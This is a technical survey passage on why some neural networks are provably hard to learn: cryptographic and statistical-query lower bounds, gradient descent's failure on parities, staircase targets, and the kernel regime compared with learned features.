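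Klivans and Sherstov reduced the depth to one hidden layer. Their hard functions are intersections of halfspaces: each hidden neuron outputs 1 for inputs on one side of a plane, and the output neuron outputs 1 only if every hidden neuron does. For d input bits, the number of hidden neurons can be any fixed positive power of d, such as √d. They assume that it is hard to approximate the length of the shortest non-zero vector in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Livni and colleagues extended the hardness result to ReLU networks. Two ReLUs can replace one threshold neuron because, for any whole number z, max(0, z) − max(0, z − 1) equals 1 if z is positive and 0 otherwise.

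### Do simpler inputs or clean labels help?

Klivans and Sherstov allowed any input distribution, and an algorithm might do better on a simple one. Daniely and Vardi (2021), in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, showed that independent Gaussian inputs are not enough to make learning easy for networks with three layers of ReLUs, including one on the output.

The proof relies on the assumption that local pseudorandom generators exist. Such a generator expands n secret bits into a much longer string, computing each output bit by applying a fixed rule to a few secret bits at randomly chosen positions. No efficient algorithm can reliably tell the string from coin flips, even if it knows the positions. This becomes a learning problem when each list of positions is an input and the corresponding output bit is its label. If 1,000 secret bits produced a million output bits,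 an efficient learner could train on part of the string and predict the rest, which would distinguish the string from coin flips and contradict the assumption.

The remaining step is to replace bits with Gaussian numbers, using a method from *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022). The sign of each number represents a bit. A ReLU network is continuous, so its output cannot jump when an input crosses zero. Extra neurons therefore force the output to zero when any input is too close to zero. These neurons do not depend on the secret, so an attacker can turn each Boolean example into a Gaussian one by giving the bits random magnitudes and adjusting the label.

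Chen and colleagues found a construction that needs only two hidden layers. Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm could learn every two-hidden-layer ReLU network of polynomial size from Gaussian inputs and noise-free labels, to a squared error of one over a polynomial in d. They proved that learning with rounding could then be solved in slightly more than polynomial time. In that problem, random vectors of whole numbers modulo q are each paired with a number, and the task is to tell whether these numbers are random or are rounded products of the vectors with a secret vector. Several proposed encryption schemes meant to resist quantum computers rely on this problem being hard. However, the theorem does not rule out learning these networks to a fixed error, such as 0.1.

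Chen and colleagues proved that, under either of two standard cryptographic assumptions, ReLU networks of some constant depth remain hard to learn to a small constant error even if the learner can choose any input and see the network's output. A student trained on a teacher's outputs is in this position if its trainer can query the teacher freely but cannot inspect its weights.

Li, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024) proved in *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that networks with one hidden layer are hard to learn from Gaussian inputs when the labels are slightly noisy. The question had been open until then. The noise is Gaussian, and its variance can be one over any polynomial in d. The number of hidden neurons must grow slightly faster than √(d log d). A fast learning algorithm that did even slightly better than always predicting the average label would yield a fast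 quantum algorithm for approximating shortest lattice vectors to within a polynomial factor. The best known polynomial-time method for that problem, from 1982, guarantees only an exponential factor.

The hard function depends on the input's projection onto a secret direction. Along that direction, the label rises and falls in a zigzag at least 2√d times per unit of distance, or 200 times when d is 10,000. Without an accurate estimate of the direction, the labels look almost random. One hidden layer can represent the zigzag with about one ReLU per corner. Gaussian projections rarely exceed a constant multiple of √(log d), which limits the number of corners needed and explains the network's width. Only an algorithm that works at exponentially small noise levels could avoid this result. Li and colleagues doubt that such a fragile algorithm would be useful, since real data always contain some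 noise.

Restricting a network's weights can make it easier to learn. A sum of ReLUs with positive output weights is convex, so it can't form a zigzag. In 2022, Chen and colleagues listed as an open problem whether such networks can be learned in polynomial time from Gaussian inputs. *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* (2026) claims to give a polynomial-time algorithm for this class.

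Even a single threshold neuron is hard to learn if the labels can be arbitrary. In *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, Huang and Juba (2026) proved under a standard lattice assumption that it is hard to find a neuron nearly as accurate as the best one, even when the inputs are Gaussian and the neurons' thresholds are zero.

### Perturbed and random weights

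The networks in these proofs have carefully chosen weights, and a small random change might destroy the structure that makes them hard to learn. *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (Daniely, Srebro and Vardi, 2023) tests this idea by adding independent Gaussian noise to every weight and bias before the learner sees any examples. The learner's running time may grow as the noise shrinks, but only polynomially in one over the noise level. An efficient algorithm exists in this setting for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and Gaussian inputs.

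They proved that no efficient algorithm can learn networks with three layers of ReLUs, again including one on the output, if local pseudorandom generators exist. In the original network, the neurons that compute the logic receive inputs of either at most −1 or at least 2. The noise is small enough that, with high probability, it changes any neuron's input by at most ½, so these inputs remain clearly negative or clearly positive and the network still computes the hard function. They also showed that networks with two layers of ReLUs are hard to learn if their inputs are bits with a little Gaussian noise added, rather than standard Gaussians.

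Much larger noise would overwhelm the original weights and leave a practically random network. The same researchers, Daniely, Srebro and Vardi, studied random networks in *Most Neural Networks Are Almost Learnable* (2023), drawing all the weights from the Gaussian distribution that engineers commonly use to start training. For any fixed depth and any fixed error ε, they gave an algorithm that learns such networks in polynomial time, on average over the weights, if the layers are wide enough. The inputs may follow any distribution on a sphere, and the algorithm can be ordinary stochastic gradient descent on a ReLU network.

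The proof shows that a random network of fixed depth is close to a polynomial of fixed degree, and such polynomials are easy to learn. But the guarantee is very weak in practice. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and an error of 0.1, the bound on the running time is the size of the network raised to a power on the order of 4 million, and the bound is far larger for deeper networks.

The theorem also requires the input distribution to be fixed before the weights are drawn. Daniely and Vardi had earlier shown that learning random networks is hard if an adversary may choose the inputs after seeing the weights. Depth has to stay fixed as well. *On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks* (2019) proves that random networks of threshold-like neurons become exponentially harder to learn as layers are added, and experiments with standard training methods showed a similar drop in learnability.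 Training also moves weights away from their random starting values, so a theorem about random networks need not apply to trained ones.

### Do natural tasks avoid the hard cases?

The cryptographic results rest on unproved assumptions, and some assumption is unavoidable. If P = NP, a fast algorithm could find a small network that fits the data, and the sample-size argument for finite classes would guarantee good predictions. A proof that no efficient algorithm can learn small networks would therefore also prove P ≠ NP, which nobody has done.

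Some of these assumptions are safer than others. *From average case complexity to improper learning complexity* (2013) derived hardness of learning from a conjecture about random logical constraints, which Allen, O'Donnell and Witmer later showed was false. By contrast, Daniely and colleagues report that one concrete candidate for a local pseudorandom generator has resisted all known attacks. The lattice results of Klivans and Sherstov and of Li and colleagues need only a worst-case assumption, which *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (2021) describes as weaker because it does not require typical lattices to be hard. Since several different assumptions lead to similar conclusions, the failure of one would not make networks learnable in general.

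A more serious objection is that these are worst cases. Cryptographers design functions to hide their structure, and there is no proof that recognising animals in photographs is like breaking a cipher. The theorems show that a target can be unlearnable even when a small network can compute it. They do not establish which additional properties natural tasks have.

One popular explanation for why networks can learn from natural data is that the data lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) shows that this property is not enough by itself, because ReLU networks with one hidden layer remain hard to learn on some inputs of this kind.

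Some practical tasks may also be hard to learn. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (Wikum, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that turn a search query into a vector so that a computer can find the documents with the best-matching vectors. On nearly all the paper's benchmarks, query vectors exist that would retrieve over 95% of the right documents. Yet on a set of reasoning-heavy queries, a fine-tuned network retrieved 98% of the right documents for the training queries and only about 25% for new ones. The paper constructs a similar task that is provably hard for a restricted class of learners, but the gap on the real benchmarks could also be due to too few training queries.

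Distillation differs from these worst cases because an efficient training procedure has already produced the teacher from data. If the data were only labelled examples of a pseudorandom function, no efficient procedure could have produced an accurate teacher. The hardness theorems therefore do not imply that a student must fail to match a trained teacher.

Richer training data can also change the result. *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) considers a single threshold neuron that repeatedly takes its own earlier outputs as input. If one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, no efficient algorithm can learn what this neuron computes from inputs and final answers alone. But as *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) explains, examples that include the intermediate steps can reveal enough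 about such a function to make it easy to learn.

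## Why does gradient descent fail on some functions a network can represent?

Gradient descent fails on parities because it learns about the target only through gradients, and for a parity the gradient is almost the same whichever subset of the input bits generated the labels. Cryptography can't explain this failure, since Gaussian elimination learns parities quickly from correct labels.

### The gradient barely depends on the target

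Suppose the input is d random bits, with each 0 written as +1 and each 1 as −1. The parity of a subset is then the product of its bits, so the label is +1 if the subset has an even number of −1s and −1 if it has an odd number.

Any two different parities are uncorrelated. Their subsets differ in at least one bit, and flipping that bit reverses one label but not the other. The product of the two labels is therefore +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half, so it averages to zero.

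Now take a network f with fixed weights, and let h be the target parity and gⱼ the derivative of the network's output with respect to weight j. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for that weight is

E[(f − h)gⱼ] = E[f gⱼ] − E[h gⱼ],

where E is the average over all inputs. Only the last term depends on the target, and it is the correlation between gⱼ and h. A single function can't correlate strongly with many functions that are uncorrelated with one another. Geometrically, the parities are perpendicular axes, and the squared projections of gⱼ onto them add up to at most its own squared length:

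Σₕ E[h gⱼ]² ≤ E[gⱼ²].

Let G² be an upper bound on the average squared length of the whole derivative vector (g₁, g₂, …). Adding up the inequality over all the weights and dividing by the number of parities, 2^d, shows that the part of the gradient that depends on the target has an average squared length of at most

G²/2^d.

*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) proved this bound for every differentiable architecture and several common losses. A bigger network may have a larger G, but each extra input bit halves the bound.

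For d = 50, the signal is typically no larger than G/2²⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of G. If the gradient on one example has length about G, averaging over n examples leaves sampling noise of about G/√n. The noise shrinks to the size of the signal only when n reaches 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵ examples. But by the formula for finite classes, about 790 examples are enough to learn such a parity with 5% error and 99% confidence, if the learner can find a parity that fits those examples.

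The bound is an average over targets at one setting of the weights, so an engineer who knew the subset could still choose weights whose gradient pointed to it. For example, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a suitable recurrent network can learn the parity of all the bits, which is a single known target. But no setting of the weights gives an informative gradient for many parities at once.

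This also limits training over many steps. Suppose the computed gradients may contain errors of up to 1/10,000 of G. The squared signals of all the parities add up to at most G², so at any one setting of the weights, fewer than 10⁸ parities have a signal larger than the error. For every other parity, the error can hide the signal, so that the training step doesn't depend on the target. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ parities over 100 bits, so for more than half of them, training could run for over 10²¹ steps without the target affecting it.

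Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on random parities of d bits. Each network had one hidden layer with 10d ReLUs, more than enough to represent any such parity. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as d grew, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time. By the earlier calculation, a parity of that size requires about a billion examples.

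### Statistical query algorithms

The argument extends to any learner that relies on approximate averages. Kearns defined this class in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* (1998), and *On the Statistical Query Complexity of Learning Semiautomata* (Giapitzakis, Fountoulakis and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definition. A statistical query algorithm chooses a function q(x, y) with values between −1 and 1 and a tolerance τ. Instead of examples, it receives some number within τ of the true average of q. If the true average is 0.20 and τ is 0.01, the answer may be anything from 0.19 to 0.21.

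A class is efficiently learnable from statistical queries if polynomially many queries suffice and 1/τ is also polynomial, where τ is the error allowed in each answer. A learner can answer each query by averaging over roughly 1/τ² examples, so any such class is also efficiently learnable from examples.

Kearns proved that the converse fails for parities over unknown subsets: no statistical query algorithm can learn them efficiently. The calculation for gradients shows why. Since y is always +1 or −1, we can split any query into two parts,

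q(x, y) = a(x) + y b(x),

where a and b do not depend on the label. The average of a is the same for every target. The average of y b(x) is the correlation between b and the target parity, and the squares of these correlations over all parities add up to at most 1. So fewer than 1/τ² parities can shift the answer by more than τ. With τ = 0.01, a query can rule out at most 10,000 of the 10³⁰ parities over 100 bits.

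Each entry of the population loss's gradient is the average of some function of one example, so gradient descent on that loss fits this model if its gradients contain errors of a size the tolerance allows. The model also covers momentum and adaptive learning rates, which only process gradients already computed. It doesn't automatically cover gradient descent on a finite training set. Furman and colleagues apply Kearns's theorem to full-batch gradient descent, which uses every training example in each step, but this is valid only if the gradients are imprecise enough relative to the number of examples.

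Gaussian elimination uses individual examples, so the theorem does not apply to it, but this also makes it sensitive to wrong labels. To find a subset of 100 bits, it needs about 100 independent equations, all correct. If 5% of the labels are wrong, the probability that 100 random examples contain no error is about 0.6%. Statistical query algorithms tolerate such noise, which is one reason theorists use them as a model of practical learning methods.

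Parities are one large family of uncorrelated functions, but there are others. Giapitzakis and colleagues studied simple machines that move between N states as they read a string of symbols. They constructed N! such machines (about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for 20 states) whose final states on a long random string are almost uncorrelated, so a statistical query algorithm can't efficiently identify which machine produced the data.

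### Smooth inputs and ordinary-looking networks

Practical inputs are usually real numbers rather than random bits, but gradient descent can fail on smooth input distributions too. *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks* (Shamir, 2016) showed this for periodic functions of a weighted sum of the inputs, such as cos(2π w*·x), where w* is a hidden weight vector.

Suppose the inputs are Gaussian and the learner trains a model of exactly the right form, cos(2π w·x). If neither weight vector is very short, the expected squared error is almost exactly

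1 − e^(−2π²‖w − w*‖²) − e^(−2π²‖w + w*‖²).

The loss is zero at w* and at −w*, which give the same function. But at a distance of 1 from the nearer one, the loss is within about 3 × 10⁻⁹ of 1. In high dimensions, a random starting vector is nearly perpendicular to w*, so if both vectors have length 3, the initial distance is about 4.2. The loss there differs from 1 by about 10⁻¹⁵⁴, and no realistic number of examples would be enough to tell which way it slopes.

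This loss has no spurious local minima or saddles, since its gradient is zero only at the two global minima and at a maximum at the origin. Shamir proved that the gradient stays almost independent of w* whatever form of network the learner trains, and for a broad class of smooth input distributions. With Gaussian inputs, the part of the gradient that depends on w* shrinks exponentially in the smaller of d and ‖w*‖². Suppose an algorithm receives gradients that may contain errors much larger than this part, though still exponentially small. Then with high probability it returns a model that does not depend on w*, unless it runs for exponentially many steps.

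Shamir also considered well-behaved targets with arbitrary inputs. His targets are small ReLU networks that add up their hidden neurons' outputs and clip the sum to between 0 and 1. No single target is hard for every algorithm, because some algorithm returns that target without looking at the data. He therefore restricted his theorem to algorithms whose predictions don't change when the same invertible linear transformation is applied to all the inputs. Gradient descent has this property if one first whitens the data, which means rescaling and rotating the inputs so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

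For such an algorithm, applying a linear transformation to the inputs has the same effect as changing the target's weights. In one dimension, for example, a neuron with weight 1 gives the same output on 5x as a neuron with weight 5 gives on x. Likewise, a linear transformation can turn any network of this kind with linearly independent weight vectors into any other of the same size. If the algorithm could learn one of these targets on every input distribution, it could therefore learn all of them, including those that are hard to learn under a standard assumption about refuting random logical formulas. Under that assumption, then, each target is hard to learn on some input distribution. Shamir concluded that explaining why gradient methods succeed requires assumptions about both the inputs and the target.

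His periodic targets oscillate quickly, but networks with ordinary weights can be just as hard. In *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent* (2020), Goel and colleagues built parity-like functions from a single hidden layer and real-valued inputs. The simplest case uses two inputs and four ReLUs:

f(x) = |x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|.

Reversing the sign of either x₁ or x₂ reverses the sign of f. So if the inputs are independent Gaussians, two such functions on different pairs of inputs are uncorrelated, for the same reason that two different parities are. The construction extends to any even number k of inputs, using 2^k neurons. With 1,024 inputs in total and 1,024 neurons, there is one such network for each set of ten inputs, which makes about 3 × 10²³ uncorrelated networks.

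*Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks* (Diakonikolas et al., 2020) proves a stronger bound for small networks. For k hidden neurons, the computation required grows as d raised to a power proportional to k. The paper also gives a polynomial-time algorithm for very small k when all the output weights are positive, so the difficulty depends on neurons being able to cancel one another.

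For real-valued labels, both bounds concern correlational queries, meaning queries for the average of the label multiplied by a function of the input. Gradient descent on the squared loss uses labels only through such averages, as the formula for the gradient shows. Other losses and other ways of using the data may avoid these bounds.

### Where the argument breaks down

A small average gradient does not prove that stochastic gradient descent will fail. As *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out, the right algorithm can reconstruct a parity from the gradients on individual inputs. On one example, the gradient of half the squared error is (f(x) − y) multiplied by the derivative of the output, so y can usually be recovered from it. The signal becomes tiny only when the gradients are averaged, because the contributions of different examples cancel.

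Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, worked out when training can exploit this. Their result depends on the batch size b and the precision ρ, the spacing between the values to which the computer rounds each gradient entry. If ρ is below 1/(8b), then for any algorithm that learns from examples, there is a network on which stochastic gradient descent does about as well as that algorithm. If the algorithm runs in polynomial time, the network has polynomial size. With a batch of 64, ten bits of precision are enough.

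The proof shows how a network can recover a whole example from batch averages:

1. Some of the network's gradients equal the share of the batch with a given property. With 64 examples, this share is a whole number divided by 64, so a precise enough gradient gives the exact count.
2. The network counts how many examples begin with 0 and how many with 1, and picks one of the two at random in proportion to the counts.
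3. It takes a fresh batch, looks only at examples with the chosen first bit, and picks the second bit in the same way.
4. It continues until only one example in the batch matches the chosen bits. The gradients then give the rest of that example directly.

The network repeats this until it has collected enough examples, and the rest of the network is a circuit that runs the chosen algorithm. If the algorithm is Gaussian elimination, stochastic gradient descent learns parities.

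With large batches and coarse gradients, this no longer works. Abbe and colleagues proved that stochastic gradient descent is no more powerful than statistical queries if bρ² exceeds a constant multiple of log(Tp/δ), where T is the number of steps, p the number of weights and δ the extra error allowed. For gradients rounded to multiples of 1/512, the batch size must exceed about 262,000 times a logarithmic factor, whereas the construction for recovering examples needs batches of fewer than 64. The theorems do not cover batch sizes between these two limits. The same holds for full-batch gradient descent, with the size of the training set in place of b.

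Therefore, no theorem can rule out that stochastic gradient descent learns parities on some network. But the networks in this proof are designed to simulate a computer program, and engineers don't train anything like them. The result doesn't contradict the failures that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observed in ordinary networks.

Query bounds can also be too pessimistic about simple tasks. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) gives an example in which the label copies one unknown input bit. With a million bits, 40 examples are nearly always enough to identify the right one, because each wrong bit has only a 1 in 2⁴⁰ chance of matching every label. A simple two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent also needs a number of examples that grows only with the logarithm of the number of bits.

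The query model gives a very different estimate if each answer is a vector, like a gradient, and τ limits the length of the error. A natural query is the average of yx/√d. Its true value is 1/√d at the correct bit's position and zero everywhere else, so an error of length 1/√d can erase the signal. Ruling out such an error when d is one million requires a tolerance below 0.001, which suggests about a million examples. Sampling noise in a real gradient may have the same length, but it spreads over all million positions instead of concentrating on the correct bit's position.

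Barzilai and Shamir analysed the noise of stochastic gradient descent directly, with one fresh example per step. When a neuron receives the input x, the gradient for its incoming weights is a multiple of x. If the average gradient is close to zero, the weight vector follows something like a random walk. In d dimensions, a random vector has a correlation of only about 1/√d with any fixed direction, so the weight vector doesn't align with the direction on which the target depends.

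They applied this to the target sin(u·x), where u is a hidden vector of length √d, with Gaussian inputs and a network with one hidden layer. With high probability, the loss stays extremely close to its starting value for at least e^(d^(1/3)) steps, even if every neuron computes a sine, as the target does. The theorem assumes a small learning rate, a loss that falls as the product of output and label rises, and a sufficiently high dimension d. The formula gives about 10⁴³ steps for d = 1,000,000 but only 22,000 for d = 1,000.

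The random-walk argument also requires that rare, very large gradients don't dominate training. Abbe and colleagues' network violates this condition because some of its neurons have gradients that vanish at certain times, so the two results don't conflict. It is an open question whether only artificial networks like this one violate the condition.

### Why sparse parities are easier

There are far fewer candidates when the hidden subset is small. Only 19,600 parities use three bits out of 50, so the same calculation gives an upper bound of G/140 on the average signal, instead of G/2²⁵. For subsets of k bits, the number of candidates grows roughly as d^k, which is polynomial if k is fixed.

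A single neuron shows how the gradient can reveal the subset. Take 51 random bits with the label y = x₁x₂, and a ReLU neuron whose incoming weights are all 1. Suppose neurons are paired with opposite output weights so that the network's initial output is zero. Ignoring its sign and the neuron's output weight, the gradient for incoming weight i is then the average of y xᵢ over the inputs that activate the neuron, multiplied by the fraction of inputs that do.

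For i = 1, the two copies of x₁ cancel and leave x₂. A neuron that switches on when most bits are +1 correlates clearly with any single bit, so the gradient is about 0.056. For an irrelevant bit such as x₃, the product x₁x₂x₃ remains. It correlates much more weakly with the neuron, so the gradient is about −0.001, 49 times smaller in magnitude. With 10,000 examples, the noise in each gradient is about 0.007, so the weights of the two relevant bits stand out after a single step. For larger subsets, the gap shrinks rapidly, and the number of examples needed grows roughly as d^(k−1).

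To study this mechanism, Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of networks on sparse parities in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022). The networks learned them, typically staying at chance accuracy for a long time and then improving suddenly. The number of steps grew roughly as d raised to a multiple of k, close to the lower bound for statistical query algorithms. Their analysis points to a difference between the gradients of relevant and irrelevant bits, rather than a random search for the right subset. The relevant weights grow steadily long before the loss changes.

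Barzilai and Shamir proved a lower bound of the same kind for Gaussian inputs. It depends on the target's information exponent k, the lowest degree (at least 1) at which a polynomial in the inputs can predict the target better than a constant can. If k is at least 2 and stochastic gradient descent uses each example once, it needs roughly d^(k−1) examples, where d is the input dimension. For example, suppose the target applies a smooth bounded function with mean zero to the input's projection on each of p perpendicular directions and multiplies the results. This target has exponent p, so with p = 4 and d = 1,000 the bound is on the order of a billion examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. Barzilai and Shamir note that with small changes to the method, such as reusing a batch, training can need fewer examples than bounds based on this exponent imply.

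### Staircases and leaps

The number of relevant bits isn't the only thing that matters. Compare two targets that depend on the same three bits:

- y = x₁x₂x₃
- y = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

Knowing one or two of the bits doesn't help predict the parity x₁x₂x₃, so a learner has to find all three together. With 50 bits, there are 19,600 possible triples. The other target has a term that depends on x₁ alone, so a learner can find x₁ by checking the correlation of y with each of the 50 bits. It can then check the products of x₁ with each of the remaining 49 bits to find x₂, and another 48 products to find x₃, for a total of 147 checks.

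A network trained by gradient descent can follow the same route. Learning x₁ gives some neurons a larger weight on that bit, which strengthens the gradient towards x₂. Theorists call such a target a staircase.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz turned this into a measure called leap complexity in *SGD Learning on Neural Networks* (2023). It applies to a target written as a sum of products of bits. The leap is the largest number of new bits that any product introduces when the products are ordered to keep that number as small as possible. The staircase has leap 1, the parity of three bits has leap 3, and x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ has leap 2.

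They conjectured that, for a target that depends on a fixed number of inputs, training time grows as d^max(leap, 2), up to logarithmic factors. For d = 1,000, this expression is a million for the staircase and a billion for the parity. They proved a version of the conjecture for some targets with Gaussian inputs and networks with one hidden layer, using a modified form of stochastic gradient descent. In their analysis, the network learns the relevant inputs in stages as training moves from one saddle point to the next.

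A function's leap does not depend on the size of its terms. If the staircase began with 0.001x₁ instead of x₁, its leap would still be 1, but a learner would need on the order of a million times more examples to detect the first correlation. A practical task may therefore have a staircase whose first term is too small for a learner to detect.

Labels for the intermediate steps can sometimes help gradient descent learn such a function. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues built a task from small images that each show a line sloping up or down. Each example contains several images, and its label is the parity of their slopes. When they trained a network only on this label, it learned more slowly as they added images to each example, and with enough images it made no progress. A network that also received the slope of each image learned much faster, and they trained it for only 2,500 steps, compared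 with 20,000 for the first network. The slope labels give the gradient a useful signal before the network can compute the parity, and a teacher's outputs might do the same for a student.

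## For which networks and tasks has learning been proved?

Deep linear networks can only compute linear functions, but gradient descent provably learns some non-linear tasks too. Many proofs cover networks so wide that training hardly changes their weights. Other proofs cover networks whose hidden layers learn useful features, but they restrict the task, the network or the training procedure.

### The kernel regime

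Suppose a network starts from weights w₀ and training changes them by u. If u is small, the first-order Taylor expansion is accurate:

f(x; w₀ + u) ≈ f(x; w₀) + φ(x)·u, with φ(x) = ∇f(x; w₀).

The right-hand side is linear in u but non-linear in x. The vector φ(x) has one entry per weight and depends only on the input and the initial weights. Training the approximation is therefore linear regression on fixed features, and its squared loss is convex in u.

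Convexity rules out spurious local minima, and for this model we can also calculate how fast the training error falls. Let rᵢ be the network's output on example i minus its label, and let r be the vector of all n errors. Suppose the loss is half the sum of the squared errors and gradient descent takes infinitely small steps.

1. The weights follow the negative gradient, so u changes at the rate −Σⱼ rⱼφ(xⱼ).
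2. The output on example i then changes at the rate −Σⱼ [φ(xᵢ)·φ(xⱼ)] rⱼ. If K is the n × n matrix of the products φ(xᵢ)·φ(xⱼ), this means that r changes at the rate −Kr.
3. Half of ‖r‖² therefore changes at the rate −r·Kr. This is at most −λ‖r‖², where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of K.

It follows that

‖r(t)‖ ≤ e^(−λt) ‖r(0)‖,

and the loss falls at least as fast as e^(−2λt). If λ is positive, the training loss goes to zero. Theorists call the function φ(x)·φ(x′) the neural tangent kernel, and networks that follow this approximation are in the kernel regime.

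Suppose there are two training examples, and K has 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1. The average of the two errors shrinks as e^(−1.9t) and their difference as e^(−0.1t), so a hundredfold reduction takes 2.4 units of time for the average and 46 for the difference. With a learning rate of 0.1, 46 units is about 460 steps. The model is slow to learn different labels for the two inputs because their features are similar. If the inputs were identical, the smaller eigenvalue, λ, would be zero and the model could never fit different labels.

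The approximation holds in wide networks because each weight has to move only a little. Suppose a network adds up the outputs of m hidden ReLUs with weights of ±1/√m. If every neuron's incoming weights move by a distance δ in a helpful direction, the output changes by roughly m × δ/√m = δ√m. To change the output by 1, each neuron's weights have to move only about 1/√m, or 0.01 if there are 10,000 neurons. A neuron's contribution to φ(x) changes only if the neuron switches on or off for that input, and a move this small switches only around 1% of the neurons.

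Proofs need much wider networks than this sketch suggests. Allen-Zhu and colleagues describe earlier theorems showing that stochastic gradient descent fits any set of distinct training inputs in polynomial time if the width is a sufficiently large polynomial in the number of examples. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, some width bounds also grow with 1/λ. Because these theorems also hold for random labels, they guarantee low training loss but not that the network will predict well on new inputs.

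### Generalisation in the kernel regime

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks*, bounded the error on new data for deep ReLU networks. They proved that both gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent reach an excess population loss on the order of

n^(−2β/(2β+γ)),

where n is the number of examples, β measures how smooth the target is, and γ, between 0 and 1, measures the capacity of the kernel's function space. With β = γ = 1 the exponent is −2/3, and reducing the excess loss tenfold takes about 32 times as many examples. For a rougher target with β = ¼, the exponent is −1/3 and the same reduction takes 1,000 times as many.

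This rate is minimax-optimal, meaning no method can guarantee a better one for all targets of that smoothness. Earlier work on regression with deep ReLU networks required a width exponential in the number of layers, and Zhou and colleagues reduced this to a polynomial in the number of layers, examples and input dimensions. The required width is still large. In their proof, the bound on the squared difference between the trained network and its linear approximation shrinks in inverse proportion to the cube root of the width, so halving the bound takes eight times as many neurons per layer.

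In *Learning of deep neural network regression estimates using gradient descent with pruning*, Kohler, Krzyżak and Römer (2026) obtained a similar guarantee for an unusual network. Before training, they set the output weights to zero and randomly remove connections so that each neuron beyond the first hidden layer receives only a few inputs. They also limit the learning rates so that their sum over the whole run is at most 2. If the target has p continuous derivatives and d inputs, the squared error shrinks with the number of training examples n as n^(−2p/(2p+d)), up to a logarithmic factor.

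For p = 2, reducing the error tenfold takes about 100 times as many examples when d = 4 and 10²⁵ times as many when d = 96. Kohler and colleagues avoid this growth only when the inputs lie near a low-dimensional surface. Their proof also relies on comparing the network with its linear approximation, but it does not use the infinite-width limit.

### What fixed features cost

A model in the kernel regime can only reweight the features its initial weights provide. Zhou and colleagues show that deep networks trained this way perform as well as kernel methods, which is the best the regime allows. Ordinary networks often do better in practice.

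Allen-Zhu and colleagues compared the two on artificial data. Each input had four numbers, drawn from a Gaussian and rescaled to length 1, and the label was

(sin 3x₁ + sin 3x₂ + sin 3x₃ − 2)² · cos 7x₄.

The experiments compared two- and three-layer networks trained normally, the same networks with only the last layer trained, and the linear approximation of the three-layer network. They covered different widths and sample sizes, with tuned learning rates. The normally trained three-layer network clearly outperformed both the two-layer network and its own linear approximation, and training only the last layer made the networks perform much worse.

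A similar gap appears on real images. *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?*, by Allen-Zhu and Li, collects results published by 2019 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A residual network classified 96% of the test images correctly, compared with 77% for a neural tangent kernel and 85% for a kernel built from random features. These figures come from separate experiments, so differences in setup may account for part of the gap. Training loss does not explain the gap, since kernels and networks can both fit the training images perfectly.

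### Tasks on which learned features do better

The theorem by Allen-Zhu and colleagues on learning smaller, smooth networks already went beyond the linear approximation. In their three-layer case, the trained weights of the two hidden layers interact, which makes the problem non-convex. However, Allen-Zhu and Li later pointed out that other fixed kernels can learn roughly the same functions. To prove that neural networks have an advantage over kernels, they needed a task that is hard for kernels.

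They chose targets of the form

H(x) = F(x) + αG(F(x)),

where F and G are smooth two-layer networks and α is small. F is the simpler part and contributes most of the label. For example, F might be two weighted sums of d inputs and G a polynomial of degree 10. As with a staircase target, a learner can find F first and then use it to find G.

Allen-Zhu and Li proved that stochastic gradient descent on a wide three-layer residual network learns such targets under any input distribution. In the example, the training set grows roughly in proportion to d. A kernel method does not learn F first, so it has to search among about d¹⁰ possible terms. Its prediction is a weighted sum with one weight per training example, so with far fewer than d¹⁰ examples it has too few weights to distinguish those terms.

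The formal comparison uses polynomials of degree k as targets. On some simple input distributions, the network reaches a squared error of α^3.9 with some number N of examples, while the error of every kernel method stays above α² for nearly all targets, even with N^(k/2) examples. If α is 0.1 and k is 10, the network's error is about 0.00013 with N examples, and a kernel method's error on nearly all targets is still above 0.01 with N⁵ examples.

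The proof requires training both hidden layers together. If the first layer were trained alone, it would miss the αG(F(x)) part and could estimate F with an error of about α. The second layer would receive only this inaccurate estimate and might be unable to correct it.

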